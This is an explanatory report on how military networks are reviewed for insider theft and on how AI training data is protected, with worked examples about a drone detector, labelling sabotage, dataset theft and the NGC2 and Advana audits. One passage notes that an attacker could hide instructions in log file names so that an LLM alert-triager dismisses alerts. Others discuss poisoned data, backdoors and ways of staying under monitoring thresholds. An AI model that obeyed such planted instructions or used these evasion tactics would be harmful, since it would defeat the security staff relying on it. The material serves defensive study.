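The Senate bill's $100 million threshold spares small companies, but a labelling contract worth far less could determine what a targeting system recognises as a tank. A better way to scale rules to risk would be to measure how much damage the altered or stolen data could do. Some small contractors would then face strict rules, and the department might have to pay for their extra security or have the labelling done on its own platform.

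## How military networks are reviewed for malicious or unusual activity

Even with stricter rules for contractors and models, a military organisation needs to know what people and programs do with its data from day to day. Network review means collecting and examining records of activity on networks and systems to find malicious or unusual behaviour. Half of the sites in the 2020 audit did not do this adequately.

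### What review adds to scanning and access control

Suppose a data scientist on the drone project copies the detector's weights to a memory stick at 11 p.m. Access control, which limits who can open which files, allows this because the job requires reading the weights. A virus scan checks files for malicious code and finds none. A vulnerability scan checks for weaknesses such as missing updates, so it doesn't detect the copying either. The theft will be discovered only if the system recorded the copying and somebody examines the record.

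The Pentagon's policy divides network defence into seven activities (DoD, 2016). Three are vulnerability assessment, vulnerability management and malware protection. Most of network review consists of two others, continuous monitoring and user activity monitoring, which examines what individual account holders do. Incident handling uses the results of both, and a warning service passes on intelligence about attacks elsewhere.

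Doing one type of review well does not make up for neglecting another. DoD's *Cybersecurity Activities Support Procedures* (2023), also known as Manual 8530.01, requires organisations to assess their systems at least once a year but lets them choose among four methods. One is a search for signs that data has already been compromised. An organisation that instead chose a penetration test, in which friendly hackers try to break in, would learn how an attacker might get in but not whether one already had.

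### Malicious activity and unusual activity

Reviewers look for known attack patterns and for departures from normal behaviour. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls these policy detection and anomaly detection. In policy detection, staff decide in advance what is undesirable, such as running a known password-stealing program. In anomaly detection, software compares activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that user or machine. The US military has used baselines for years, and in 2012 the Defense Department told the services to "conduct anomaly-based detection activities", the Federation of American Scientists reported.

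Activity can fit either description, both or neither.

| Activity on the drone project | Matches a known attack | Departs from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen account runs a password-stealing program at 3 a.m. | Yes | Yes |
| A currency-mining program runs every night, as it did when the team first recorded its baseline | Yes | No |
| A new data scientist reads the whole image set for the first time | No | Yes |
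| A labeller marks a few tanks as trucks among the day's 400 images | No | No |

A reviewer cannot equate unusual activity with malicious activity, because the new data scientist is harmless but the labeller is not. Activity that matches a known attack can also be innocent, for example when authorized testers run a hacking tool.

A simple baseline uses an average and a standard deviation. If a data scientist opens 300 images a day on average, with a standard deviation of 60, a day with 600 images is (600 − 300)/60 = 5 standard deviations above normal, and the software raises an alert. But a thief could open 5% more images each week. The daily total would double in about 14 weeks, and a baseline recalculated every month would rise with it.

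### From a recorded event to a decision

| Step | In the drone example | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Record events | The cluster logs each login, file read and command, with the account, device and time | System administrators |
| Gather and protect logs | Copies go to a server that the cluster's administrators cannot alter | Administrators and a cybersecurity service provider |
| Apply rules and baselines | Software compares new events with known attacks and past activity | The service provider, or insider-threat staff for individual users |
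| Sort alerts | Analysts discard obvious false alarms and rank the rest | The same teams |
| Investigate | An analyst checks a large download against work assignments and door records | The service provider, the insider-threat hub or criminal investigators |
| Act | Staff suspend an account, isolate a machine or restore files | The system's owner, sometimes on orders from Cyber Command |

A cybersecurity service provider is a team that defends other organisations' networks. An official can authorize a system only if the system is aligned with one of these teams or with the parent organisation's own network-defence office. US Cyber Command, which directs the defence of the department's networks, evaluates the teams every three years. The National Security Agency searches for coordinated attacks across several networks at once.

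Companies can do some of this work, but the manual requires government personnel to decide which events count as incidents, report them and run user activity monitoring. Reviewers need round-the-clock access to data from network sensors and a diagram no more than a year old showing where those sensors are. Organisations must keep incident reports and data for one year. That rule covers incidents already identified, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary logs from the months before will be kept.

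Three controls in the NIST catalogue describe a system owner's duties. SI-4 requires monitoring for attacks and unauthorised use. AU-6 requires staff to review and analyse logs at set intervals and report what they find. AC-2(12) requires them to watch accounts for atypical use, such as logins at unusual hours. NIST lets organisations define "atypical" and choose how often to review logs, so a site can follow the wording of AU-6 and still review them too rarely to stop a theft.

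The *Cloud Cyberspace Protection Guide* (DoD, 2025) also divides the work of protecting commercial clouds and the military network between two kinds of team. One protects the military network from incidents involving outside clouds, and the other protects the systems and data inside those clouds. Both might need to see the same download of drone images. Neither covers the labelling contractor's own network, so the contractor has to monitor it and report incidents to the department.

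Cyber Command's evaluators give an organisation 120 days' notice, which is enough time to clear a backlog of alerts. Simulated unauthorized activity, another method in the manual, gives organisations a better idea of everyday performance. A tester could copy a harmless file from the drone cluster as a thief would and time how long it takes someone to ask about it.

### What user activity monitoring collects

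User activity monitoring records much more than logins. The manual calls for software that can capture keystrokes, the full content of applications and screen images, and track files. The software should also alert staff in near real time when a user does something on a list of triggers, such as copying many files to a removable drive.

Policy on monitoring unclassified networks has shifted. The manual, in effect since May 2023, calls for a minimum level of user monitoring on both unclassified and classified systems. Judging by its title, an August 2023 Pentagon memo announced a "stand-down" of the user activity monitoring programme on the everyday unclassified network. The Department of Defense absorbed and cancelled that memo in its December 2024 instruction, which lets organisations decide, based on risk, how much to monitor unclassified systems. The manual remains in force, however, and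 CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from a Pentagon information centre, still listed it in November 2025. A security officer on the drone project's unclassified network could reasonably read these documents as requiring anything from basic logging to screen capture.

### Why most alerts are false

Like the scanner for altered drone images, an accurate detector of malicious activity can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless activity is much more common. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy.

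Suppose a military network has 100,000 sessions a day, each running from login to logout, and ten are malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious sessions and has a false alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 1% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged session is malicious:

P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) / [P(M) × P(A | M) + P(H) × P(A | H)]

M stands for a malicious session, H for a harmless one and A for an alert. P(M) is 0.0001, P(H) is 0.9999, P(A | M) is 0.9 and P(A | H) is 0.01.

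P(M | A) = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9%

Each day the detector raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Catching every malicious session would barely help, because only ten of the 1,010 alerts, still about 1%, would be true. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could raise only nine false alerts across the 99,990 harmless sessions, a false alarm rate of about 0.009%. The analysts would then have 18 alerts to review, which would take three hours.

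Axelsson made this argument using the example of a small office network that produced a million log records and two intrusions a day. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% would be real if it caught 70% of them. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real. He doubted that any detector could reach a rate of one in 100,000 while still catching more than half of the intrusions. In a later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he softened this claim a little, writing that the required rate was perhaps unattainable "in some cases".

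Axelsson acknowledged that his figures for intrusions were assumptions. A small network has a different problem. If the drone cluster has 200 sessions a day and one malicious session a year, the same 90% detector raises two false alarms a day. One person could check them all, but only about one alert in 800 would be real. Axelsson believed that people learn to ignore alarms when so few are real, even if they have time to investigate. He mentions old advice among security specialists that the best time to defeat a building's alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to hearing it go off by mistake.

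One remedy is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" because investigating every alert is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In the example with 100,000 sessions, a second independent alert about the same session would raise the probability that it was malicious from 0.9% to about 45%, and a third would raise it to 99%. But real alerts are seldom independent, because an employee with an odd but innocent habit will set off the same rule repeatedly. Waiting also gives an intruder more time, which is a problem when some break-ins take less than three hours.

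Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should study false alarms as closely as real attacks. If 300 of the 1,000 daily false alarms came from an unregistered backup account, registering it would remove those 300, but a thief who then took over the account would be harder to spot.

### What detection research has achieved

Few organisations publish logs of real insider attacks, so researchers rely heavily on two public collections. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division simulated one. Its version 6.2 contains about 135 million events from 4,000 invented employees over 516 days, with five malicious insiders added by experts. The other, which Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015, contains 58 days of real, anonymised activity from about 12,000 users, during which a friendly "red team" attacked the network.

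In 2017 Aaron Tuor and colleagues trained a neural network on the CERT data to predict each employee's normal behaviour, and flagged behaviour as suspicious when the model predicted it poorly. On average, the malicious activity ranked as more suspicious than 95.5% of all activity. That is a large improvement over reading logs at random, but in a workforce of 4,000 it could still rank roughly 180 people as more suspicious than the culprit on a given day.

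In 2018 the team treated log entries from Los Alamos as sentences and trained a small language model on them. Given a random red-team event and a random ordinary one, the model ranked the red-team event as more suspicious 98% of the time. On average, 2% of ordinary events ranked above a red-team event, which would be 20 million events in a collection with a billion logins.

Newer systems use large language models that can explain in words why they flagged an activity. Audit-LLM, published in 2024, divides the work among several agents, which plan the investigation, build tools to search the logs and debate the conclusion. In 2025 Chenyu Li and colleagues described RedChronos, in which language models vote on whether activity looks malicious. They reported that it matched or beat earlier methods on two versions of the CERT data, and that it reduced manual log review by about 90% at the Chinese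 social media company Xiaohongshu. The second result is more relevant to an armed force because it comes from a working company, but it does not show how many attacks the system missed.

Language models could help most with sorting alerts. If a detector raised 1,000 false alerts and nine true ones, a model that dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones would leave analysts with about ten false alerts and eight or nine true ones. This would work only if the model made different mistakes from the detector. An attacker could also hide instructions in the logs, for example in a file name, telling the model to dismiss the alert.

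Results are likely to be worse on a military network for several reasons. The CERT data simulates both employees and insiders according to its designers' assumptions, so the insiders may stand out more clearly than real ones. If researchers split one insider's days between the training and test data, the model may learn to identify the person rather than the behaviour. All the labelled attack logins in the Los Alamos data came from four computers, so a model could do well by flagging logins from those machines. Neither dataset includes staff using chatbots or AI agents. Both are also old enough that a large language model may have been trained on discussions of the answers.

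Axelsson raised a similar objection in 1999 to an evaluation that had reported low false alarm rates. Developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data, so he thought the test had not properly measured false alarms. A military organisation could get a more useful figure by adding a few simulated thefts to its own logs, running a detector on them for a month, and counting how many alerts its staff could investigate.

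### The Army's NGC2 prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new battlefield platform, combines data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and supplies it to planning, drone and AI applications. In an internal memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote that "we cannot see what users are doing". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,'* (2025), a Reuters report on the memo, says the prototype let any authorized user open all applications and data, regardless of clearance, and kept no log of what users did.

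The prototype failed at the first step of the review process because it did not record events. Reviewers had nothing to compare with a baseline, and a later investigation would have had no evidence. Chiulli also warned that an adversary could gain lasting access undetected, and told the Army to treat the system as a very high risk. One outside application had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 that the Army still had to assess. The memo describes weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but the report mentions no actual compromise.

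Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. Anduril, which leads the prototype's development, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said its team had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. An early prototype can reasonably have flaws, and an authorizing official's job is to find them before wide use. But Anduril had advertised a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract, and there will never be a record of which data people opened during the period without logs.

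By August 2026, Army teams were scanning software continuously, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), which reported from a test in the Mojave Desert. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether somebody had compromised it. The incident shows anomaly detection leading to quick action on an application, but it does not show that the Army can now see what each user does, which Chiulli had complained it could not do.

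Soldiers had struggled to enter long passwords on their tablets while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, so vendors redesigned the system to require only one login, with other security checks running in the background. This makes the tablets usable in combat, but if a second soldier picks up an unlocked tablet, the log may record that soldier's actions as the first soldier's.

The platform is due to be in wide use before the Army has finished testing its defences. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. After a test in early 2026, Army evaluators listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future events. The platform has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, so reviewers will also have to combine logs that may be in different formats.

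### Jack Teixeira and the warnings nobody followed up

NGC2 lacked records, but in the Teixeira case people had a warning and failed to act on it. Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Air National Guard's 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod, shared top-secret information with other users of the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year and received a 15-year sentence.

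Jack Teixeira's supervisors recorded concerns about his behaviour in internal memos that prosecutors later filed in court. He was seen taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022. Supervisors told him the next month to stop making "deep dives" into it, but in January 2023 he was seen reading intelligence unrelated to his work. An Air Force investigation found that members of his unit failed to take proper action after learning of this behaviour, but it found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

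The Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* covers the unit's environment, which made unusual behaviour harder to recognise, as well as its compliance with rules. The inspector general criticised the practice of giving support staff intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work, because it made it less clear who needed to know what. An IT specialist reading about the war in Ukraine may therefore have seemed close to normal. A few colleagues knew more but chose not to report everything, fearing that security officials would overreact.

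The FBI used logs from other government agencies to show that Teixeira had opened a particular document about a day before its contents appeared online, and that he searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on the day the press first reported the leak. As with Google's logs of Linwei Ding's uploads, investigators could use these logs to reconstruct the theft, but the logs did not lead anyone to stop it.

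The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) treats monitoring networks and analysing the combined information as separate parts of a programme. Teixeira's unit already had several warnings from people, so more keystroke records might have made little difference unless someone combined them with what his colleagues had seen. One memo about note-taking is weak evidence, but three memos in five months, together with a log of searches unrelated to his job, would have justified suspending his access during an investigation.

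The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, relieved the wing's commander, and took the intelligence group off its mission (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members*, 2023). In a memo of 30 June 2023, the defence secretary called for a joint office for insider threats and cyber capabilities (Roessler, *5 Early Warning Indicators That Are Key to Protecting National Secrets*, 2023). Roessler, who works for the monitoring company DTEX, argues that the defence department should concentrate on data that reveals a risk early. The Teixeira case supports this, although his unit's earliest useful warnings came from people, not software.

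### Privacy, morale and cost

Screen capture and keystroke records can reveal an employee's medical appointments, family problems or complaints to an inspector general. A dishonest supervisor could use them to identify a whistleblower. Insider-threat hubs must follow privacy and whistleblower rules, and the department's instruction also gives a senior official for privacy and civil liberties independent oversight of the intelligence support the hubs receive. The manual requires organisations to divide duties among staff and review people with privileged access to sensitive information. NIST's SI-4 also requires them to obtain a legal opinion on their monitoring.

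These protections are worthwhile, but they rely on people inside the same department. Collecting less would be a stronger safeguard. Staff could keep ordinary logs for everyone and begin recording a person's screen only after a defined trigger, with approval from someone outside that person's chain of command. However, the recording would miss whatever the person did before the trigger.

Critics also argue that constant surveillance makes honest staff feel distrusted. Reviewing everyone by the same rules is less insulting than singling people out, and clear records can protect an honest employee whose password is stolen. Staff may also keep quiet about a colleague, as some of Teixeira's colleagues did, if they expect a report to ruin that person's career over a misunderstanding. An organisation can reduce that fear by responding to a first warning with a conversation and a temporary limit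 on access.

The storage needed for monitoring depends mainly on what the organisation records. If each log entry takes 500 bytes, a million entries a day fill 500 megabytes. Capturing a 200-kilobyte image of every user's screen every ten seconds for eight hours produces 576 megabytes per person, so 1,000 people generate 576 gigabytes a day. The images would also contain much of the secret material that the organisation is trying to protect, and an intruder would find it all in one store.

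Analysts are usually harder to find than storage. A team as small as the Army's in the 2020 audit could not have investigated hundreds of alerts a day. A shared service provider can watch several small projects around the clock for less than it would cost to give each its own team. But its analysts won't know a project's routines, such as the drone engineers starting a new training run every other Thursday, so each project still needs to name someone who can tell them.

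## What network review can and cannot show about AI data

An analyst who knows the drone team's schedule can use network logs to tell a training run from a theft. The logs do not show whether a label is correct, but some other threats to AI data leave clearer traces in them.

### The trace each threat leaves

| Threat | Trace | Where it is recorded | Harmless activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
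| Changed labels | Edits to finished labels, or an odd mix of vehicle types | The labelling tool's edit history | Corrections after supervisors change the guidance |
| Added data | New files and a higher image count | Storage log, dataset version history | A delivery of new drone images |
| Copied dataset | One account reads terabytes and sends them elsewhere | Storage and cloud logs, traffic records at the network's edge | A backup, or a move to another cloud |
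| Copied weights | One read of a small file | The model store's log, records of removable drives | A technician loading the detector onto an aircraft |
| Extraction by queries | Many systematic questions or pictures | The chatbot's or detector's request log | Testers measuring accuracy |
| Malicious package | A new program version, then a connection to an unfamiliar server | Installer log, workstation monitoring, traffic records | A routine update |
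| Junk inputs | A jump in inputs, detections or computing cost | Request log, bills, the analysts' queue | An exercise, or a real enemy convoy |

Several organisations hold the records. The edit history, for example, is on the contractor's system. A sensor at the network's edge cannot replace it, because encrypted traffic reveals little more than its size and destination. The drone team has to arrange for the contractor to send the history to the reviewers.

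The size of a transfer does not help reviewers spot copied weights, because the detector's weights file is only 100 megabytes. Logging every read of that file works better. If eight people are allowed to open it and they do so 30 times a month, one person can check each read against the work schedule. This avoids the many false alarms that general monitoring produces on a large network.

People who copy a model by querying it can spread their queries across thousands of accounts, as Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of doing, so that no single account shows heavy use. Malicious packages may also be getting harder to spot. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which someone used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways of evading them.

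### An authorized labeller changes 500 labels

Suppose one of the 25 labellers wants the detector to miss tanks. About 3% of the images show a tank, so this labeller's 40,000 images include about 1,200 that do. The labeller marks 500 of those as trucks.

If the labeller changes 500 finished labels in one evening, the tool records 500 edits from one account. This is easy to notice if labellers normally correct eight a day. An analyst might still dismiss it if supervisors had just issued new guidance on camouflage nets, since every labeller would then have hundreds of corrections to make. Checking what the edits changed would help the analyst tell tampering from honest correction, because honest corrections rarely all change "tank" to "truck".

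A more careful labeller enters the false labels the first time, at five a day, so there are no edits to count. The account opens its 400 assigned images during working hours, and its network logs look the same as an honest colleague's.

The labels themselves still hold a clue, because this labeller has reported 700 tanks where about 1,200 would be normal. If the contractor assigns images at random, the standard deviation of the count is √(40,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 34, so a shortfall of 500 is almost 15 standard deviations. If each labeller instead handles one region, the shortfall might only mean that few tanks were there. Random assignment takes little effort and makes the comparison possible, but a team that reviews only logins and downloads would not run it.

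### A stolen contractor account copies the dataset

In the second incident, a thief gets a labeller's password. The contractor has carelessly given the account access to the whole image store, which holds five terabytes. The account normally reads 400 images, or two gigabytes, a day, but the thief wants the whole store.

Suppose the store raises an alert when an account reads 50 gigabytes in a day. A thief copying at one gigabit per second reaches that limit in less than seven minutes. If an analyst suspends the account half an hour later, the thief has about 275 gigabytes, or 55,000 images (5.5% of the set). If nobody reads the alert until the next morning, the thief may already have everything, since the full copy takes 11 hours.

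The login may also come from an unfamiliar device or country, and the files go to a destination the labeller has never used. These clues make this the easiest of the three incidents for network review to catch.

Review could still fail. A thief who knew the limit could stay under it by taking 49 gigabytes a day and finish in 102 days. The labels alone are 500 megabytes, a quarter of the account's ordinary daily traffic, so taking them would not trigger the alert. If the store is on the contractor's own network, the alert also goes to the contractor, which may have nobody on duty at night.

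### Altered public images arrive through normal collection

The drone engineers also use 200,000 public street photographs. In the third incident, someone alters 300 of them before the publisher releases the dataset. An engineer with the right permissions downloads it from the usual address. The download is the expected size, and a virus scan finds only ordinary pictures. The files match the publisher's list of hashes because the publisher computed the list from the altered pictures.

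Nothing here matches a known attack or departs from a baseline. More sensitive alerts would not help either. If the log would look the same whether or not the photographs were altered, then

P(log | altered) = P(log | clean)

and by Bayes' rule P(altered | log) = P(altered). After reading the log, the analyst knows no more about the photographs than before.

For data collected from the web, NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them. This suits pictures of well-known objects, but most street photographs appear in only one place. If an organisation can't check web-crawled data properly, the agency recommends not using it until there is some way to establish trust in it.

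If somebody later discovers the alteration, the engineers can use the download record to check which version they fetched and when, and work out which detectors were trained on the altered data.

### What the Pentagon's guide asks of monitoring

Under the Department of Defense's 2025 guide, AI teams and cybersecurity staff should write a monitoring strategy that suits the system's mission. The guide lists three things that monitoring should detect: departures from expected, trained behaviour; junk data meant to influence the output; and hostile inputs or other actions that make the monitoring more expensive.

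Reviewers can watch for departures from trained behaviour by comparing the detector's current output with its output in testing. Suppose it reported trucks in 12% of test images, but in 18% of the 10,000 images from one week of flights. Chance would usually move the figure for that many images by only about 0.3 percentage points, so something has changed. The cause could be snow, a new area, tampering or an actual convoy. However, a backdoor that hides three trucks would move the figure by 0.03 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

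An opponent can exploit the cost of monitoring. Suppose the team pays for a second model to recheck every image the detector is unsure about, usually 200 a day. The opponent paints odd patterns on vehicles and raises that number to 8,000, which multiplies the bill by 40. The team could cap the rechecks at 500 a day and choose the images at random, but each image would then have only about a 6% chance of being rechecked.

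The guide gives less detail on how often to check. It says staff should scan for vulnerabilities and insecure code whenever they add a model, and review security controls at least once a year. It leaves the department's AI office and system owners to decide how often to monitor performance and how far it may fall. The guide's suggested controls include log review for development but not for deployed systems or monitoring, although the department's ordinary rules may still require it there. A team that used only the guide's lists could overlook the logs of a detector already in service.

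Monitoring tools that use AI also need oversight. NSA notes that a merger or reorganisation can change who opens which data, and an AI system might mistake that change for a security threat. In a military unit, a deployment or a change of command could have the same effect.

### When an official accepts an unmonitored system

The Department of Defense lets authorizing officials accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system "in certain use cases", which the guide does not list. The official must document and justify the decision in the system's plan of action and milestones, a running list of its known weaknesses and planned fixes. The official must also do so in an exception to policy, a formal permission to depart from a rule.

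A detector on an aircraft that cannot transmit in flight is a plausible case, because nobody can monitor its outputs live. The aircraft can still save them, along with a sample of the images, for technicians to examine after landing. A useful justification would include how long the detector goes unmonitored, what the team examines instead, and what happens if the aircraft doesn't return. With only a statement that monitoring was impractical, the next official couldn't tell whether that was still true.

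### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Other checks can cover some of what network review misses. As with the street photographs, a hash can show that data has not changed since somebody computed the hash, but not that the data was correct to begin with. If the engineers hash the labelled drone images after the dishonest labeller has finished, the hash will still match even though 500 labels are false.

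A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so separate hashes for the million images take up only 32 megabytes. Separate hashes let the team find which image changed, while a single hash for the whole set would show only that something had changed. People who can edit the images should not have write access to the system that stores the hashes. Otherwise an intruder could replace both an image and its hash.

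A digital signature also shows whose secret key was used to sign the data. This stops an outsider from passing off altered data as the contractor's work, unless the outsider steals a key. It does not stop the dishonest labeller, who has a valid key.

Provenance is the documented origin of data and the record of every change to it. One way to build the additions-only record, or ledger, that NSA recommends is to make each entry's hash depend on the one before:

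hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, such as "image 5,210 relabelled from tank to truck", H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. Changing entry 400 changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controlled the whole ledger could recompute all of these hashes, so the team should send the latest hash to another organisation each day.

Under NSA's 2025 guidance, engineers who permanently crop or flip an image store the result as a new entry and document the change. They verify the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database. The agency also suggests that buyers ask for a formal certification that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data, but this certification would not cover compromises the seller had missed.

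When NSA (2025) released the guidance, it named system owners and administrators in the Defense Department, national security systems and the defence industry as an especially important audience. NSA encourages them to adopt the practices but does not require them to. If the labeller confessed a year later, provenance records would let the team pull out the 40,000 affected images and list every detector trained on them. Without the records, the team would have to recheck all one million images.

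### The guidance that followed in 2026

In March 2026 agencies including NSA, from eight countries in all, expanded an Australian publication on the AI supply chain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the main additions, including quarantining and testing data before use and checking whether models perform as expected. The new text supplements NSA's guidance and refers readers to it for ordinary data security.

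*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, available in full from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, acknowledges that hashes and signatures miss changes made before publication and advises that prevention often works better than detection for data risks. The three incidents support this, because a well-chosen data source or a tighter permission would have helped before any log existed.

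A short case study in it says that joint reporting on AI data security confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. If this refers to NSA's 2025 guidance, the claim is overstated, because that guidance explains how attackers could poison data and how little it would cost them, but does not describe a specific attack.

Quarantine goes further than opening outside files on a separate machine, because the data stays there until automated tests have also checked it for signs of poisoning. The tests would catch the 300 altered pictures only if they could recognise the alteration.

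### Second opinions on labels and models

Two-person approval is the most direct obstacle for a dishonest labeller. The Department of Defense calls it dual authorization and lists it among the controls to consider during development. If every edit to a finished label needs a colleague's approval, someone who steals one password can't complete an edit alone. But approving 500 edits at ten seconds each takes 83 minutes, and a bored or tired colleague may approve them without checking. Two people could also both be wrong to approve the street photographs.

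Having a second person approve every new label would nearly double the work, so the contractor could audit a share instead. It would learn much more by auditing each labeller separately than by sampling the whole set. Suppose a second person relabels 5% of each labeller's images without seeing the first label, and honest labellers make mistakes in 1% of images. An honest labeller's sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 errors, and the dishonest labeller's about 45. An honest labeller would almost never reach 45 by chance. The audit would take one person 125 working days.

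The smaller 1% check, which takes 25 days, can lead reviewers to accuse the wrong person. A sample of 400 would contain about four errors for an honest labeller and nine for the dishonest one, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 24 honest labellers would also have nine or more. The type of error would help to tell them apart, since honest mistakes should go in both directions.

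Testing the finished detector is another check, but the 500 false labels affect fewer than 2% of the roughly 30,000 tank images, so overall accuracy might barely change. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is also compromised, so the test images should come from people who had no part in labelling the training set.

The same guidance suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers. The drone team could train a second detector without the street photographs, which would take about ten more days on the cluster. If the two detectors gave different answers about a certain kind of vehicle, the team would check the photographs first. The comparison could still miss a backdoor, as other tests of a finished model can.

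### What the 2026 Advana audit measured

The Pentagon's inspector general, now also called the DoW OIG, has since examined Advana, a department-wide platform with much more data than any collection in its 2020 audit. Advana held about 65.7 petabytes in May 2025, more than 13,000 times the size of the drone dataset. The Department of War's January memo, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), calls the programme a cornerstone of the department's efforts to use its data.

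DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) looked at how data enters Advana from 387 non-financial systems. The platform's managers had no data-sharing agreement for 78 of those systems. Of 29 users with special privileges to change how data arrives, 26 had access forms that did not properly support that access. Fourteen forms for contractors listed expiry dates that had passed, one of them in May 2019. The auditors did not test whether anyone had extended those dates, so some of the contractors may still have needed access.

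The audit also found no effective process for monitoring user access, meaning checks on who still needed an account rather than on what people did with it. Advana disables accounts after 180 days without use, so someone who changed jobs but logged in every few months could keep access indefinitely unless a supervisor asked for its removal.

Advana also had no platform-wide checks that incoming non-financial data was accurate and complete. The auditors wanted tests of properties such as length, format and acceptable values. These would catch a date in the wrong field, but they would miss a tank labelled as a truck, because "truck" is an acceptable value.

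Officials said they had not thought the controls were required for such a large and complicated system, and blamed staff shortages for some of the gaps. They also said more than 10,000 users could manage connections, too many to review in practice. DoW OIG answered that it wanted reviews only of users with special security privileges. The officials were right that reviewing every user would be difficult, but reviewing 29 people is practical. When the audit came out in May, ten of its 12 recommendations were unresolved.

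These figures show whether controls were in place, not how often staff would notice false or stolen data. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) advises developers of highly capable AI agents to validate their monitors as well as run them. The advice is voluntary and was not written for military datasets. Its definition of an incident covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed, which excludes an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions.

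The drone team could still borrow the idea. A tester could plant false labels in a copy of the dataset on ten occasions and record how many of the ten plantings the staff found, and how quickly. If the staff missed all ten, the team could be 95% confident that the staff's true detection rate was below 26%.

### Is review mostly compliance work?

Critics argue that reviewing AI networks mainly produces paperwork for auditors, and much of the evidence supports them. Advana's managers had validation checks for data from financial systems, which outside accountants audit every year, but not for other data. The Department of War later announced a clean opinion on the War Data Platform's controls, covering November 2025 to June 2026. That examination concerned financial reporting, so it does not show whether anyone has altered a label.

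Supporters of review reply that it deters sabotage, limits damage and supplies evidence afterwards. It could plausibly deter a labeller who knows that a colleague will recheck some of the work. This effect is hard to measure because a person who decides against sabotage leaves no record. Review also does little to deter a foreigner who alters street photographs and never accesses a military network.

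The case for reviewing networks to limit damage is stronger, but it depends on how quickly an analyst responds. In the second incident, an analyst who responds within half an hour saves more than 94% of the images, while one who responds the next morning may save none, and the department would pay for the logging in both cases.

Network review is most dependable as a source of evidence. Google's logs showed Linwei Ding's earlier uploads, and government logs helped the FBI trace Jack Teixeira's searches. With AI data, engineers can also use good records to identify which models to withdraw, even when investigators never identify the culprit.

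Some routine compliance work also prevents harm directly. ExecutiveGov reported that 73 of 82 AI uses at the Agriculture Department, a civilian agency, lacked an authorization to operate. Security staff can hardly monitor systems they don't know about, so even a routine inventory would help. Following up on the contractors' expired forms on Advana also helps if it leads an administrator to close a forgotten account that a thief could use, but the critics are right if the administrator only enters a new date.
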